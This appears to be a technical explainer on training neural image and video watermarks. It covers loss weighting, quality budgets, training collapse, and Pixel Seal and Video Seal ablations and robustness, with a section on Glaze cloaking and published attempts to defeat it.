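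The benchmark probably overstates how secure the methods are, because it doesn't include fully adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular watermark. A method with a high score has withstood mostly general-purpose attacks, and an attacker who studies that method may need a much smaller change to defeat it.

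## Weights, budgets and hard constraints

In most watermarking models, engineers settle the trade-off between quality and robustness by choosing the weights in a sum of losses:

$$L = \lambda_q L_{\text{quality}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{discriminator}} + \lambda_m L_{\text{message}}$$

For Pixel Seal, Souček and colleagues set $\lambda_m = 1$ and $\lambda_d = 0.1$, and left out the quality loss.

Each loss influences training in proportion to its weight multiplied by the size of its gradient. The gradient's size depends on the units of the loss and on how close the model is to minimizing it. For a discriminator loss, it also depends on the discriminator, which keeps changing during training.

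In *ResGuard*, the residual-specificity loss can add far more to the total loss than the image's squared error does, although its weight is smaller (0.5 versus 0.7). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image with a PSNR of 40 dB has an MSE of 0.0001, which adds 0.00007 to the total. An embedder that puts the same pattern on every image adds about 0.35 through the residual-specificity loss, or about 5,000 times as much. The gradients of the two losses may differ by a smaller or larger factor.

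### One bit in 1,000 pixels

A one-bit watermark is simple enough to show exactly what a weight does. The embedder and extractor share a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each pixel of a 1,000-pixel picture. To write a 1, the embedder changes each pixel by $a$ grey levels in the direction of its sign. To write a 0, it makes the opposite changes. The extractor multiplies each pixel's value by its sign and adds up the results.

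The mark contributes $1{,}000a$ to that total. The picture's own content and any later edits act as noise, with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels per pixel. Over 1,000 independent pixels, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 632. The extractor reads the bit wrongly when the noise outweighs the mark, which happens with probability

$$P_{\text{error}} = Q\!\left(\frac{a\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right)$$

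where $n$ is the number of pixels, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The MSE is simply $a^2$.

Now let training choose $a$ by minimising $P_{\text{error}} + \lambda a^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that leads to each amplitude:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Amplitude $a$ | PSNR | Bit errors |
|---|---|---|---|
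| 0.090 | 1 | 48.13 dB | 5.7% |
| 0.013 | 1.5 | 44.61 dB | 0.9% |
| 0.0011 | 2 | 42.11 dB | 0.08% |

All three rows are on the frontier, and the weight determines which one results. Doubling the amplitude requires cutting the weight by a factor of about 85, so trying weights in equal steps would waste most of the trials.

With $\lambda = 1$, the two losses have equal weights, but the result depends on the scale of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 255, training settles at a PSNR of 59 dB and the extractor gets 33% of bits wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, every squared error is 65,025 times smaller, so the same weight gives a PSNR of 39.6 dB and a bit error rate of about 0.001%.

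### Frontier points that no weight can reach

In the one-bit example, each point on the frontier can be reached with some weight, because the curve of error rate against MSE bends towards the origin along its whole length. Other frontiers bulge away from the origin in places. Suppose there are only three possible models, and training minimises the message loss plus $\lambda$ times the quality loss.

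| Invented model | Quality loss | Message loss | Sum at $\lambda = 0.5$ | Sum at $\lambda = 1$ | Sum at $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 1 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 11 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Strong | 9 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 19 |

Medium is on the frontier because neither Faint nor Strong beats it on both losses. However, its sum is lower than Faint's only if $\lambda$ is below 0.6 and lower than Strong's only if $\lambda$ is above 1.67, so it never has the lowest sum of the three.

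On a plot with quality loss on the horizontal axis and message loss on the vertical axis, the weight sets the tilt of a straight ruler that slides out from the origin. The first model the ruler touches has the lowest weighted sum. Medium lies farther from the origin than the straight line between Faint and Strong, so the ruler always touches one of those two first. Minimising message loss while keeping quality loss below 7 does select Medium.

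A service could average 5 on both losses without Medium by using Faint for half its pictures and Strong for the rest. But half the pictures would then carry the most visible mark, which would not suit a photographer who wants every picture to look clean.

Whether a frontier bulges can depend on the choice of units. PSNR ranks marked pictures exactly as MSE does, but in the one-bit example a loss that rewards PSNR behaves differently from one that penalizes MSE. PSNR grows without limit as the mark fades, so an empty watermark gives the lowest possible loss at any positive weight on PSNR. If the weight is small, training that starts from a strong mark can still settle at a useful amplitude, but only because gradient descent stops at a local minimum.

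### Penalties above a budget

Engineers can state the acceptable damage directly, as a budget $p$ for some quality score $V$ where lower is better, and penalise only the excess:

$$L = L_{\text{message}} + \alpha\,\max(0,\ V - p)$$

The penalty and its gradient are zero while distortion is below the budget, so training can use the whole budget to make the message more reliable. If the budget in the one-bit example is an MSE of 2, the best mark within it has an amplitude of 1.41 and gives a PSNR of 45.1 dB and an error rate of 1.3%.

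The penalty weight $\alpha$ still matters, though less than $\lambda$ did. At an MSE of 2, the error rate falls by about 0.018 for each extra unit of MSE. If $\alpha$ is larger than 0.018, the penalty for exceeding the budget outweighs the drop in error rate, and training settles at exactly 2. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it settles at an MSE of 2.4 instead. But a very large $\alpha$ makes the gradient jump where the MSE crosses the budget, so the model may bounce back and forth across it.

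Codecs can treat file size in the same way. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022), which introduced EnCodec, describes a version that learns how many bits to give each part of its compressed signal. The training loss penalizes the estimated bit rate only while it exceeds a target. With an ordinary weight on bit rate, training would keep pushing the rate down after the codec had met the target, at the expense of sound quality.

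### A multiplier that adjusts itself

A Lagrange multiplier removes the need to guess the penalty weight. Training minimises $L_{\text{message}} + \lambda(V - p)$, and after each step, or every few steps, the software updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \rho\,(V - p)\big)$$

The number $\rho$ sets how fast the weight moves. It rises while the model is over budget and falls while the model is under.

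With the budget still at 2, suppose the one-bit example starts at $\lambda = 0.0011$, where the MSE is 4. With $\rho = 0.002$, the excess of 2 raises the weight to 0.0051, and the best amplitude at that weight gives an MSE of 2.9. The updates continue until the weight reaches 0.018 and the MSE reaches 2. The final weight is also the rate at which the error rate falls as the budget increases, so raising the budget by 0.1 would lower the error rate by slightly under 0.2 percentage points.

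This method still minimises a weighted sum at every step, so it has trouble where the frontier bulges. With a budget of 7 and the three invented models, training would pick Strong, raise the weight, switch to Faint, lower the weight and switch back. Adding a penalty on the squared excess over the budget can keep the model between the two. The update also usually uses a batch's average score, so a batch can meet the budget even if one picture in it looks terrible.

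### Hard caps

A hard cap is a step inside the model that makes larger changes impossible, so it applies to every picture. The simplest version is projection. If the change $\delta$ is longer than a limit $r$, the software shrinks it to fit:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{r}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\right)$$

Makarov and colleagues did this to their attack on speech models after each gradient step. In a watermarking model, the same operation belongs between the embedder and the extractor during training, so that the extractor learns to read marks of the permitted size.

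Enforcing a PSNR floor is a projection with the limit given in decibels. For a floor of $P$ dB, the root-mean-square change may not exceed $255 \times 10^{-P/20}$ grey levels, or about 2 at 42 dB. *Multiple Watermarking Algorithm Based on Spread Transform Dither Modulation* (2016) held PSNR at 42 dB while comparing several ways of embedding three watermarks in one picture, so any difference in robustness had to come from the method rather than from a stronger mark.

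A PSNR floor is a weak guarantee of visual quality. Of the nine watermarking models that Souček and colleagues scored, only Video Seal 0.0 would meet a floor of 50 dB, and its artefacts are easy to see.

Amplitude scaling caps each pixel separately. Pixel Seal's embedder outputs a pattern with values between −1 and 1, and the model multiplies it by 0.2, so no pixel can change by more than a fifth of the full range, or 51 grey levels. That is a very loose cap, since the model's PSNR of 47 dB on photographs corresponds to a typical change of about 1.1 grey levels. The JND map tightens the cap in smooth areas, and the discriminator loss does much of the rest. Souček and colleagues retrained the model with different combinations of these controls:

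| Quality controls in training | Visibility (JND score, lower is better) | Bit accuracy after combined edits |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude cap, JND map and discriminator loss | 0.44 | 94% |
| The same, plus squared error at weight 0.1 | 0.41 | 91% |
| The same, plus squared error at weight 1.0 | not measured | 50% |
| Amplitude cap and JND map only | 0.96 | 97% |
| Amplitude cap and discriminator loss only | 1.34 | 97% |

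The model with two caps and no learned quality loss left a mark that almost 75% of observers would notice. Replacing the map with the discriminator loss made the mark even more visible, so the cap and the loss seem to correct different faults. The small gap between the first two rows may mean little, because Souček and colleagues warn that different random starts can change the outcome of such training considerably. The failure at a weight of 1.0 is harder to attribute to a random start, and no one could have derived that limit from the formula.

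*Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024), which marks chosen regions of a picture, adds its JND map only in a second phase of training. After the first phase, the mark is too visible. Applying the map makes the message harder to read, but further training with the map recovers the original robustness. The paper reports that this is easier than training with perceptual losses that compete with the message loss. The two-phase training doesn't guarantee an invisible mark. This model, listed as WAM in the earlier comparison, had a JND score of 0.95.

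### Balancing gradients

Gradient balancing gives the weights a fixed meaning by removing the natural size of each gradient. In EnCodec, four of the losses depend only on the output sound $\hat{x}$. One compares waveforms, one compares spectrograms, one comes from the discriminators, and one compares the discriminators' internal features for the original and the output. For each loss, the software computes the gradient $g_i$ with respect to the output and keeps a running average of its length, $\langle\lVert g_i\rVert\rangle$. It then sends the following back into the network:

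$$\tilde{g}_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}\cdot\frac{g_i}{\langle\lVert g_i\rVert\rangle}$$

If two losses have gradients of length 0.01 and 5, and weights of 1 and 3, the second loss supplies 99.9% of the total length in an ordinary weighted sum. After balancing, it supplies 75%, which is its share of the total weight. EnCodec's main model uses weights of 0.1, 1, 3 and 3, so the two discriminator-based losses supply about 85% of the total length. *HILCodec* (2024), a lighter audio codec, adopted the same balancer because it stabilises training and makes the choice of weights less critical. The audio watermark AudioSeal also uses gradient balancing.

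*High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* compares training with and without the balancer for 14 sets of weights, all on music. SI-SNR is the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio, and ViSQOL automatically estimates how listeners would rate the sound. Higher is better for both. The weights are listed in the order waveform, spectrogram, discriminator, features.

| Weights | SI-SNR with balancer | SI-SNR without | ViSQOL with balancer | ViSQOL without |
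|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10.3 dB | 6.2 dB | 4.16 | 3.89 |
| 1, 2, 100, 1 | 8.4 dB | −35.8 dB | 4.05 | 2.82 |
| 2, 1, 1, 4 | 10.5 dB | 7.7 dB | 4.06 | 4.03 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 10.5 dB | 8.2 dB | 3.65 | 4.00 |

A discriminator weight of 100 ruined the codec without the balancer but did only modest harm with it. SI-SNR was higher with the balancer in all 14 cases, and ViSQOL in 11. The three exceptions all had a large weight on the waveform and small weights elsewhere. The balancer enforced those poorly chosen weights, while the unbalanced gradients happened to soften their effect. The comparison included no listening test, so the evidence that the balancer stabilizes training is strong, but the evidence that it improves sound is weaker.

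The balancer also changes the problem that training solves. In a weighted sum, the gradient of a loss shrinks as the model comes close to satisfying it, which gives the other losses more influence. Dividing by the average length restores the gradient to full size. In the one-bit example, the message gradient always pushes the amplitude up and the quality gradient always pushes it down. Once both have fixed lengths, the one with the larger weight determines the direction at every amplitude, so the mark either vanishes or grows without limit. Balancing probably suits a codec because a codec has many output values and noisy batches, and its losses mostly favor the same outputs. A watermark's message and quality losses oppose each other much more directly.

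VQGAN, an image model that compresses pictures into a list of codes, uses a simpler rule for one weight. According to *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020), the discriminator loss gets the weight

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert\nabla_{G_L} L_{\text{reconstruction}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{G_L} L_{\text{discriminator}}\rVert + 10^{-6}}$$

where $\nabla_{G_L}$ is the gradient with respect to the last layer of the decoder. If the reconstruction gradient has length 2 and the discriminator gradient has length 0.5, the weight is 4 and both end up with length 2. The tiny constant prevents division by zero.

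Later tests did not favour this rule. In *LiteVAE* (2024), which trains similar image compressors, a constant weight gave slightly better results. The adaptive weight made the ratio of the two gradients more uneven and training less stable, especially in low-precision arithmetic. *Epsilon-VAE* (2024) also found no benefit and fixed the weight at 0.5. One likely reason is that the rule equalises gradients at a single layer and follows every fluctuation from batch to batch, whereas EnCodec's balancer averages over many batches. The rule also amplifies weak discriminator gradients, even though a weak gradient may mean that the discriminator has little useful to contribute.

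### Multiple-gradient descent

Multiple-gradient descent looks for a step that improves every loss at once. With a message gradient $g_m$ and a quality gradient $g_q$, it takes the shortest vector that a weighted average of the two can produce:

$$d = \gamma g_m + (1-\gamma) g_q, \qquad \gamma = \frac{(g_q - g_m)\cdot g_q}{\lVert g_m - g_q\rVert^2}$$

If $\gamma$ falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the software sets it to the nearer endpoint. The optimizer then moves the model's weights a small step in the direction $-d$.

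Suppose a model has two parameters, with $g_m = (2, 0)$ and $g_q = (-1, 1)$. The formula gives $\gamma = 0.4$ and $d = (0.2, 0.6)$. The dot product of $d$ with each gradient is 0.4, so a step against $d$ lowers both losses at the same rate. The plain sum of the gradients is $(1, 1)$, and a step against it lowers the message loss but leaves the quality loss unchanged.

Two papers on watermarking language-model text use this method to balance detection against preserving the text's meaning. *Token-Specific Watermarking with Enhanced Detectability and Semantic Coherence for Large Language Models* (2024) cites a proof that the method converges to a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step improves both losses. *Learning to Watermark* (2025) notes that with two losses, the best $\gamma$ is easy to calculate using the formula above.

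However, a Pareto-stationary point may be a poor compromise. In the one-bit example, the two gradients point in opposite directions at every positive amplitude, so $d$ is zero and the method stops wherever it starts. An empty watermark is also Pareto-stationary if the quality loss is squared error, because that loss has zero gradient there. The method can find changes that improve one goal without harming the other, but once none remain, somebody still has to choose between quality and robustness.

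### Choosing the strength after training

Engineers can postpone the choice by training the networks once and adjusting the pattern's strength afterwards. *WSMN* (2020) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good strengths. The algorithm tries many settings, measures the MSE and the bit errors after five simulated edits, and keeps the settings that no other setting beats on every measure. These settings form a frontier, from which the user picks one. Because the algorithm never adds the measures together, it can also find points on the frontier's outward bulges, which a weighted sum misses.

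A simpler option is to give users a slider for $\alpha$ in $x_w = x + \alpha w$. Users' judgment of how their own picture looks is better evidence than any proxy, but they can't see how robust the watermark is. A photographer who notices a faint texture in the one-bit example and lowers the amplitude from 2 to 1 would unknowingly make errors about 70 times as frequent. The software could reduce this risk by testing the extractor on a few edited copies before saving the file.

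The table compares the methods. Where one guarantees something about quality, the guarantee covers only the computed score, which people may not agree with.

| Method | What it guarantees | What engineers have to tune | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No minimum for either requirement | One weight per loss | Results depend on units, and some frontier points are out of reach |
| Penalty above a budget | A score near the budget, if the penalty is steep enough | The budget and the penalty weight | A low penalty weight lets the model overspend |
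| Lagrange multiplier | An average score within budget, if training settles | The budget and the speed of the updates | The weight can swing back and forth, and single pictures can exceed the budget |
| Hard cap | Every output stays within the cap | The size of the cap | A permitted change can still be visible, and a tight cap can leave no room for the message |
| Gradient balancing | Each loss's average share of the gradient | The shares | Directly opposed losses may not settle at a compromise |
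| Adaptive discriminator weight | Similar gradient sizes at one layer | Very little | Gradients elsewhere can become uneven |
| Multiple-gradient descent | Small steps that harm neither loss | The step size | Training can stop at an arbitrary compromise |
| Strength control for users | The user can inspect the picture before release | The range and default of the control | Users can't see how robust the mark is |

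### The perceptual budget in Glaze

Glaze computes a separate cloak for each artwork, so it can enforce a budget picture by picture. It first picks a target style $T$ that differs clearly from the artist's own. A style-transfer model then makes $\Omega(x, T)$, a version of the artwork $x$ with the same subject in the target style. Finally, Glaze searches for a cloak $\delta$ that makes the artwork resemble this version to an image generator:

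$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\lVert \Phi(\Omega(x,T)) - \Phi(x+\delta)\big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\max(\text{LPIPS} - p,\ 0)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network that turns a picture into the features a generator works with, and LPIPS compares the cloaked artwork with the original. Since the two versions show the same subject, the cloak mostly has to change style features. Shan and colleagues found that earlier cloaking tools, designed to counter face recognition, spread their budget across every feature and protected style poorly even when the cloak was highly visible.

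The limit is a penalty for exceeding the budget $p$ rather than a hard cap, so a cloak can go slightly over $p$ if $\alpha$ is too low. Shan and colleagues chose $p$ by asking artists, who rated the protection successful in 4.6% of cases without a cloak, 93.3% at $p = 0.05$, 95.9% at 0.1 and 96.1% at 0.2. Most artists were willing to post cloaked work at 0.05. Quadrupling the budget to 0.2 added less than three percentage points of protection, but it made the cloak plain to see, and only about a third of artists would post work with it. Shan and colleagues settled on 0.05.

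A third of artists would accept a visible cloak, which surprised the researchers. Some of these artists explained that losing their style would be far worse than a drop in picture quality, and over 80% already posted low-resolution copies or put visible watermarks on their work. An acceptable budget therefore depends on the harm people fear as well as on how visible the change is.

These protection figures apply to a mimic who trains on the cloaked files as they are. Shan and colleagues also tested noise and compression, and artists still rated protection successful in more than 85% of cases. However, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that readily available image processing weakened Glaze and two similar tools, often so much that people rated the imitations about as highly as imitations trained on unprotected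 art. Even switching to different, ordinary training software reduced Glaze's protection. The raters were paid online workers, because most of the artists approached were reluctant to take part, so artists might have noticed differences that these raters missed.

Hönig and colleagues also argue that the mimic has an advantage whatever the result of any single test. The artist has to act first and can't change a picture's cloak once someone has downloaded it, while the mimic can wait for better methods and try several. Shan and colleagues had acknowledged this problem in the original paper, which warns that a future countermeasure might leave protected art vulnerable.

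Glaze's developers had already disputed one attempt to remove cloaks. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the IMPRESS code and reported several limitations of the method. They conceded more in their reply to Hönig and colleagues, confirming that the processing had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on the second, and they released an update with stronger protection. They added that the processing destroys detail in the art, particularly in textured work, so the mimic loses quality as well.

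Researchers still disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compare it to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes defeat them. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists will post work they would otherwise have kept offline. Artists who have to post pictures to find customers gain from any obstacle to mimicry, provided the cloak does little damage to the work. Those who post only because they trust the cloak may end up worse off, and an update can't protect copies that others have already saved. The University of Cambridge reported in 2025 that another group had found serious weaknesses in Glaze and a related tool, NightShade, which together had almost nine million downloads.

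Part of the weakness comes from the objective, which limits the damage to the picture and maximises the effect on $\Phi$ but does not include later processing. The search therefore does not favour cloaks that survive such processing. Shan and colleagues could add simulated processing to the search, much as an attack layer does for a watermark. The cloak would then have to withstand more within the same budget of 0.05, and the mimic could still choose a method that the simulation left out.

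## Training image and video watermarks

Glaze targets a network that is already trained. A watermark embedder is harder to train at first because its extractor is trained at the same time. An untrained extractor does no better than chance, so its gradient gives the embedder little useful direction. The quality loss has a clear gradient from the start, and it always favours a weaker watermark. Joint training therefore often ends with no watermark at all, a failure known as collapse.

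### Why training collapses

An invented loss with two parameters, which comes from no published system, shows how this happens. Let $a$ be the strength with which the embedder writes one bit, and let $c$ be the extractor's gain, or how strongly it reacts to the pattern. The extractor's evidence for the correct bit is the product $ac$, and the loss is

$$L = \log(1 + e^{-ac}) + \lambda a^2$$

The first term is the message loss. It equals 0.69 when $ac = 0$, which corresponds to guessing, and approaches zero as $ac$ grows. The second term is a squared-error loss. The derivatives are

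$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -\frac{c}{1+e^{ac}} + 2\lambda a, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = -\frac{a}{1+e^{ac}}$$

Both are zero at $a = c = 0$, because neither a stronger pattern nor a more sensitive extractor helps without the other.

Much better solutions exist. With $\lambda = 1$, a faint pattern of $a = 0.1$ and a gain of $c = 50$ give a total loss of only 0.017. Training that starts from tiny random values does eventually move away from zero, but it may take a long time. Near zero, the distance grows in proportion to $e^{rt}$, where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size and

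$$r = -\lambda + \sqrt{\lambda^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}}$$

| Quality weight $\lambda$ | Escape rate $r$ | Steps to grow 100-fold (step size 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | about 920 |
| 1 | 0.118 | about 3,900 |
| 10 | 0.0125 | about 37,000 |

An engineer who saw bit accuracy stay at 50% for tens of thousands of steps would probably stop the run.

Weight decay, which engineers often use to discourage large parameters, can make longer training useless. If it adds a penalty of $\kappa c^2$ on the extractor's gain, the empty watermark has the lowest possible loss once $\lambda\kappa$ exceeds 1/16. At $\lambda = 10$, any $\kappa$ above 0.00625 is enough. Bit accuracy stays at 50% in this case too, so an engineer can't use it to distinguish a model that is slow to leave the empty watermark from one that has no solution with lower loss.

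The example leaves out edits to the picture, and practical optimisers rescale gradients, so its numbers don't carry over to real models. It does suggest two remedies: leaving out the quality loss until the extractor works, and starting with a strong pattern. If a fixed factor $\alpha$ multiplies the embedder's output and there is no quality loss, the escape rate is $\alpha/2$, which is 0.5 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.1 for $\alpha = 0.2$.

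### How Meta trained Pixel Seal

Pixel Seal, which Meta published in December 2025, uses both remedies. Its embedder has 43.8 million parameters and writes a 256-bit message, and its extractor has 33.4 million parameters and reads the message. Training has three stages and uses only the message loss and the discriminator loss.

In the first stage, Souček and colleagues used the message loss alone, with the pattern at full strength ($\alpha = 1.0$). The marks were easy to see, but the two networks learned to communicate. Once bit accuracy stopped rising, the second stage added the discriminator loss and gradually reduced $\alpha$ to 0.2:

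$$\alpha = 0.2 + 0.8\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\varphi\right)$$

Here $\varphi$ rises from 0 to 1 during the stage. Halfway through, $\alpha$ is still 0.77, so about 70% of the reduction comes in the second half. The third stage continues training at $\alpha = 0.2$, and engineers can use it to adapt the model to particular images or edits.

The discriminator sees an exaggerated or softened version of the mark, depending on the boosting factor $\beta$:

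$$\hat{x}_w = x + \beta(x_w - x)$$

With $\beta = 2.5$, a change of 2 grey levels becomes a change of 5 in the discriminator's input, which makes faint artefacts easier to detect. Boosting also multiplies the gradient that reaches the embedder by $\beta$, so $\beta = 2.5$ has some of the same effect as raising the weight on the discriminator loss from 0.1 to 0.25. Souček and colleagues report no run that separates the two effects. The released model uses $\beta = 1$.

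To save computation, the embedder works on a copy of the picture shrunk to 256×256 pixels. The software then enlarges the pattern to fit the original, which can spread it across an edge, for instance from a roof into the clear sky beside it. Pixel Seal therefore computes its JND map from the full-size picture and applies it to the enlarged pattern to weaken any part that has spread into the sky.

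Earlier models often trained only on small pictures, so training never exposed the extractor to a watermark pattern that software had enlarged and then shrunk. Souček and colleagues included both steps in training. They used pictures of varied proportions, with sides of 256 to 768 pixels, and applied the edits and the discriminator before shrinking the picture for the extractor.

They then tested the effect of each choice by changing it and retraining the model. The table gives results on 100 photographs. Geometric edits include cropping and rotation, and the combined edit consists of cropping, JPEG compression and a brightness change.

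| Version | PSNR | Visibility (JND score, lower is better) | Bit accuracy, geometric edits | Bit accuracy, combined edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released settings | 47.0 dB | 0.44 | 93% | 94% |
| Squared error added, weight 0.1 | 47.1 dB | 0.41 | 92% | 91% |
| Squared error added, weight 1.0 | not measured | not measured | 50% | 50% |
| No discriminator loss | 44.9 dB | 0.96 | 95% | 97% |
| No JND map | 43.1 dB | 1.34 | 93% | 97% |
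| $\beta = 0.5$ | 46.2 dB | 0.56 | 95% | 96% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 50.1 dB | 0.30 | 90% | 86% |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ from the start | not measured | not measured | 50% | 50% |
| Discriminator loss from the start | not measured | not measured | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed 256×256 pixels | 46.8 dB | 0.45 | 81% | 68% |

Souček and colleagues stopped the three collapsed runs after 100 epochs in which bit accuracy did not change. Those runs might have recovered much later, as in the two-parameter example with a large $\lambda$, but few developers could train for that long.

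### The case against perceptual losses

Souček and colleagues argue that losses such as squared error and LPIPS are poor measures of what people see, and that training on them leaves visible artefacts. Their ablations support a narrower claim, that Pixel Seal doesn't need a squared-error loss when it already has an amplitude cap, a JND map and a discriminator loss. Adding a squared-error loss at a weight of 0.1 changed little. At a weight of 1.0, training produced no watermark, so there were no artefacts to inspect. This failure shows that training is sensitive to the weight, but not that squared error causes visible artefacts.

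Two of the three collapsed runs used no perceptual loss. In one, the discriminator loss started too early, and in the other, the pattern was too weak at the start. Bad timing can therefore cause collapse with any choice of quality loss. A useful further test would be to add squared error at a weight of 1.0 only after the extractor has learned to read the message, but Souček and colleagues don't report this test.

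Pixel Seal also keeps two fixed rules about how much each pixel may change, the amplitude cap and the JND map. Removing the map made the mark more visible than removing the discriminator loss did. The cap and the map keep the marked picture close to the original, which is normally the role of squared error. The results therefore favour building a limit on the change into the model over adding a competing loss such as the discriminator's.

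Squared error need not cause collapse. *Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Meta model, learned a 96-bit watermark from a message loss, squared error and a discriminator loss, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. Training balanced the gradients at the embedder's last layer, so the message loss supplied 62.5% of their total length, squared error 31% and the discriminator loss 6%. In the two-parameter example, such balancing magnifies the weak message gradient near zero, which may help explain why the model learned a watermark.

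Fernandez and colleagues also tried LPIPS and another perceptual loss, based on Watson's model of human vision, but found the gains too small to justify the extra complexity. This agrees with the doubts about perceptual losses, though here the losses brought little benefit rather than doing harm. The finished model, listed as Video Seal 0.0 in the earlier comparison of quality measures, had an excellent PSNR but plainly visible artefacts.

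### How robust Pixel Seal is

Pixel Seal's main advantage is its robustness to geometric edits. On 1,000 AI-generated images, its average bit accuracy after such edits was 95%, compared with 83% for Video Seal 1.0 (a later version with a 256-bit message) and 77% for InvisMark. Most models handled JPEG compression well, so JPEG tests no longer distinguish between them.

InvisMark recovered 94% of its bits after the combined edit and Pixel Seal recovered 91%, but InvisMark's message has only 94 usable bits. Random guesses match at least 9 bits out of 10 with a probability of about 1%, but at least 90 out of 100 with a probability below $10^{-16}$. Souček and colleagues therefore also report $-\log_{10} p$, where $p$ is the probability that random guesses would match at least as many bits as the watermark reader did. The average was 50 for Pixel Seal and 22 for InvisMark, so Pixel Seal gives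 much stronger evidence that a known message is present.

Souček and colleagues also treat $p$ as a reliable false-positive rate that needs no testing on unmarked pictures. This is valid only if an extractor's output on an unmarked picture behaves like fair coin tosses. Gowal and colleagues reject this assumption because earlier work found that it usually fails, and they set their detection threshold with real pictures. $p$ is useful for comparing messages of different lengths, but a service that might wrongly accuse someone of posting a fake should measure its error rate directly.

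Independent results support the advantage on crops. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* tested 25 combinations of image watermark and strength, and Pixel Seal at $\alpha = 0.15$ had the highest overall score. After a crop to a quarter of the image's area, Pixel Seal read 83% of its bits correctly, while Video Seal and every version of TrustMark did no better than chance. WAM, which looks for a watermark at every pixel, read 96% correctly.

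Pixel Seal's watermark strength can't be reduced much before bit accuracy falls below the required minimum. In the same benchmark, average accuracy at $\alpha = 0.125$ was 96.5%, which met the minimum, but accuracy on one collection of small photographs was 93.6%, which did not. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the average was also too low, at 90.7%. For a fainter mark, retraining with a larger $\beta$ would probably work better than weakening the released model, because retraining lets the extractor adapt.

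### Marking video

Compression and motion make video harder to watermark than still images. A codec such as H.264 stores some frames almost in full and describes many others by how parts of the picture move between frames. It also saves space by discarding faint detail, which can damage a well-hidden watermark. In tests by Fernandez and colleagues, 99% of Video Seal's bits survived JPEG compression of images, but only 85% survived video compression.

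H.264 has no usable gradient, so they trained through it with a straight-through estimator. Compressing clips is slow and leaves room for only a few in each batch, which makes training unstable. They therefore trained on images for 800 epochs before adding 32-frame video clips. In a smaller experiment with 16-bit messages, models trained only on video had very low bit accuracy. Training on images and then on compressed video worked best, especially under heavy compression, and did not lower PSNR. As in Pixel Seal, the model succeeded when it first learned to send a message under easy conditions.

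Near the end of training, they froze the embedder and kept training the extractor. Bit accuracy rose in their tests while the watermark stayed the same, so robustness improved with no loss of quality. This improves the achievable trade-off between the two, and it suggests that some models look less robust than they could be only because their extractors need more training.

Extraction can also use many frames. Video Seal reads a message from each frame, with a confidence score for every bit, and averages the results over the clip. Longer clips gave higher accuracy. Giving more weight to frames with higher confidence scores raised accuracy by only about one percentage point after the hardest edits, so Fernandez and colleagues kept the plain average.

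Generating a new pattern for every frame takes a lot of computation, so Video Seal generates one for every fourth frame and copies it to the next three. If a cyclist rides past, the copied pattern stays where the cyclist was, and viewers may see a shadow or a flicker. Copying over longer stretches hardly reduced robustness, so visible artefacts limit how much computation this method can save. Even with the short interval, Fernandez and colleagues warn that Video Seal's artefacts can annoy viewers when PSNR and VMAF scores are very high.

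Pixel Seal uses temporal pooling instead. Its embedder reduces each frame to a coarse summary, then builds the watermark pattern from that summary and the finer detail. Neighbouring frames usually have similar summaries, so the embedder averages the summaries over four frames and runs its innermost layers once for all four. The outer layers still process every frame, which lets the fine pattern follow movement. The method needs no training on video. With the setting used in the main tests, pooling made embedding 1.7 times as fast, and bit accuracy after combined edits was 69%, compared with 68% without pooling. A faster setting made embedding 2.2 times as fast but lowered bit accuracy to 66%.

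Souček and colleagues conclude that pooling doesn't affect visual quality, but the only quality score they give for these versions is PSNR, which stayed within 0.1 dB. PSNR can miss flicker. CVVDP, which they used on still images, would have been a better test, and a viewing study would have been better still.

They also compared the models on 121 AI-generated videos and 96 real ones. Here the combined edit included H.264 instead of JPEG. Each cell gives bit accuracy on generated videos, then on real videos.

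| Model | Message length | Compression | Geometric edits | Combined edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal 0.0 | 96 bits | 86% / 81% | 82% / 83% | 70% / 64% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 bits | 89% / 87% | 88% / 87% | 63% / 59% |
| Pixel Seal | 256 bits | 86% / 86% | 97% / 98% | 70% / 68% |

Pixel Seal's lead after the combined edit probably comes from its resistance to cropping, since Video Seal 1.0 did slightly better under compression alone. Pixel Seal may have done worse under compression because it wasn't trained on video. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* points out that robustness learned from simulated edits depends on which edits the training included.

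None of the three models reliably recovers a full message after the combined edit. Detecting a known message is easier, but the results vary widely around the averages. If Pixel Seal had read exactly 68% of the bits in every real video, its $-\log_{10} p$ would have been about 8. The reported average was 24, so most of the message must have survived in some videos or at some compression settings, and almost none of it in others.

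### SynthID-Image

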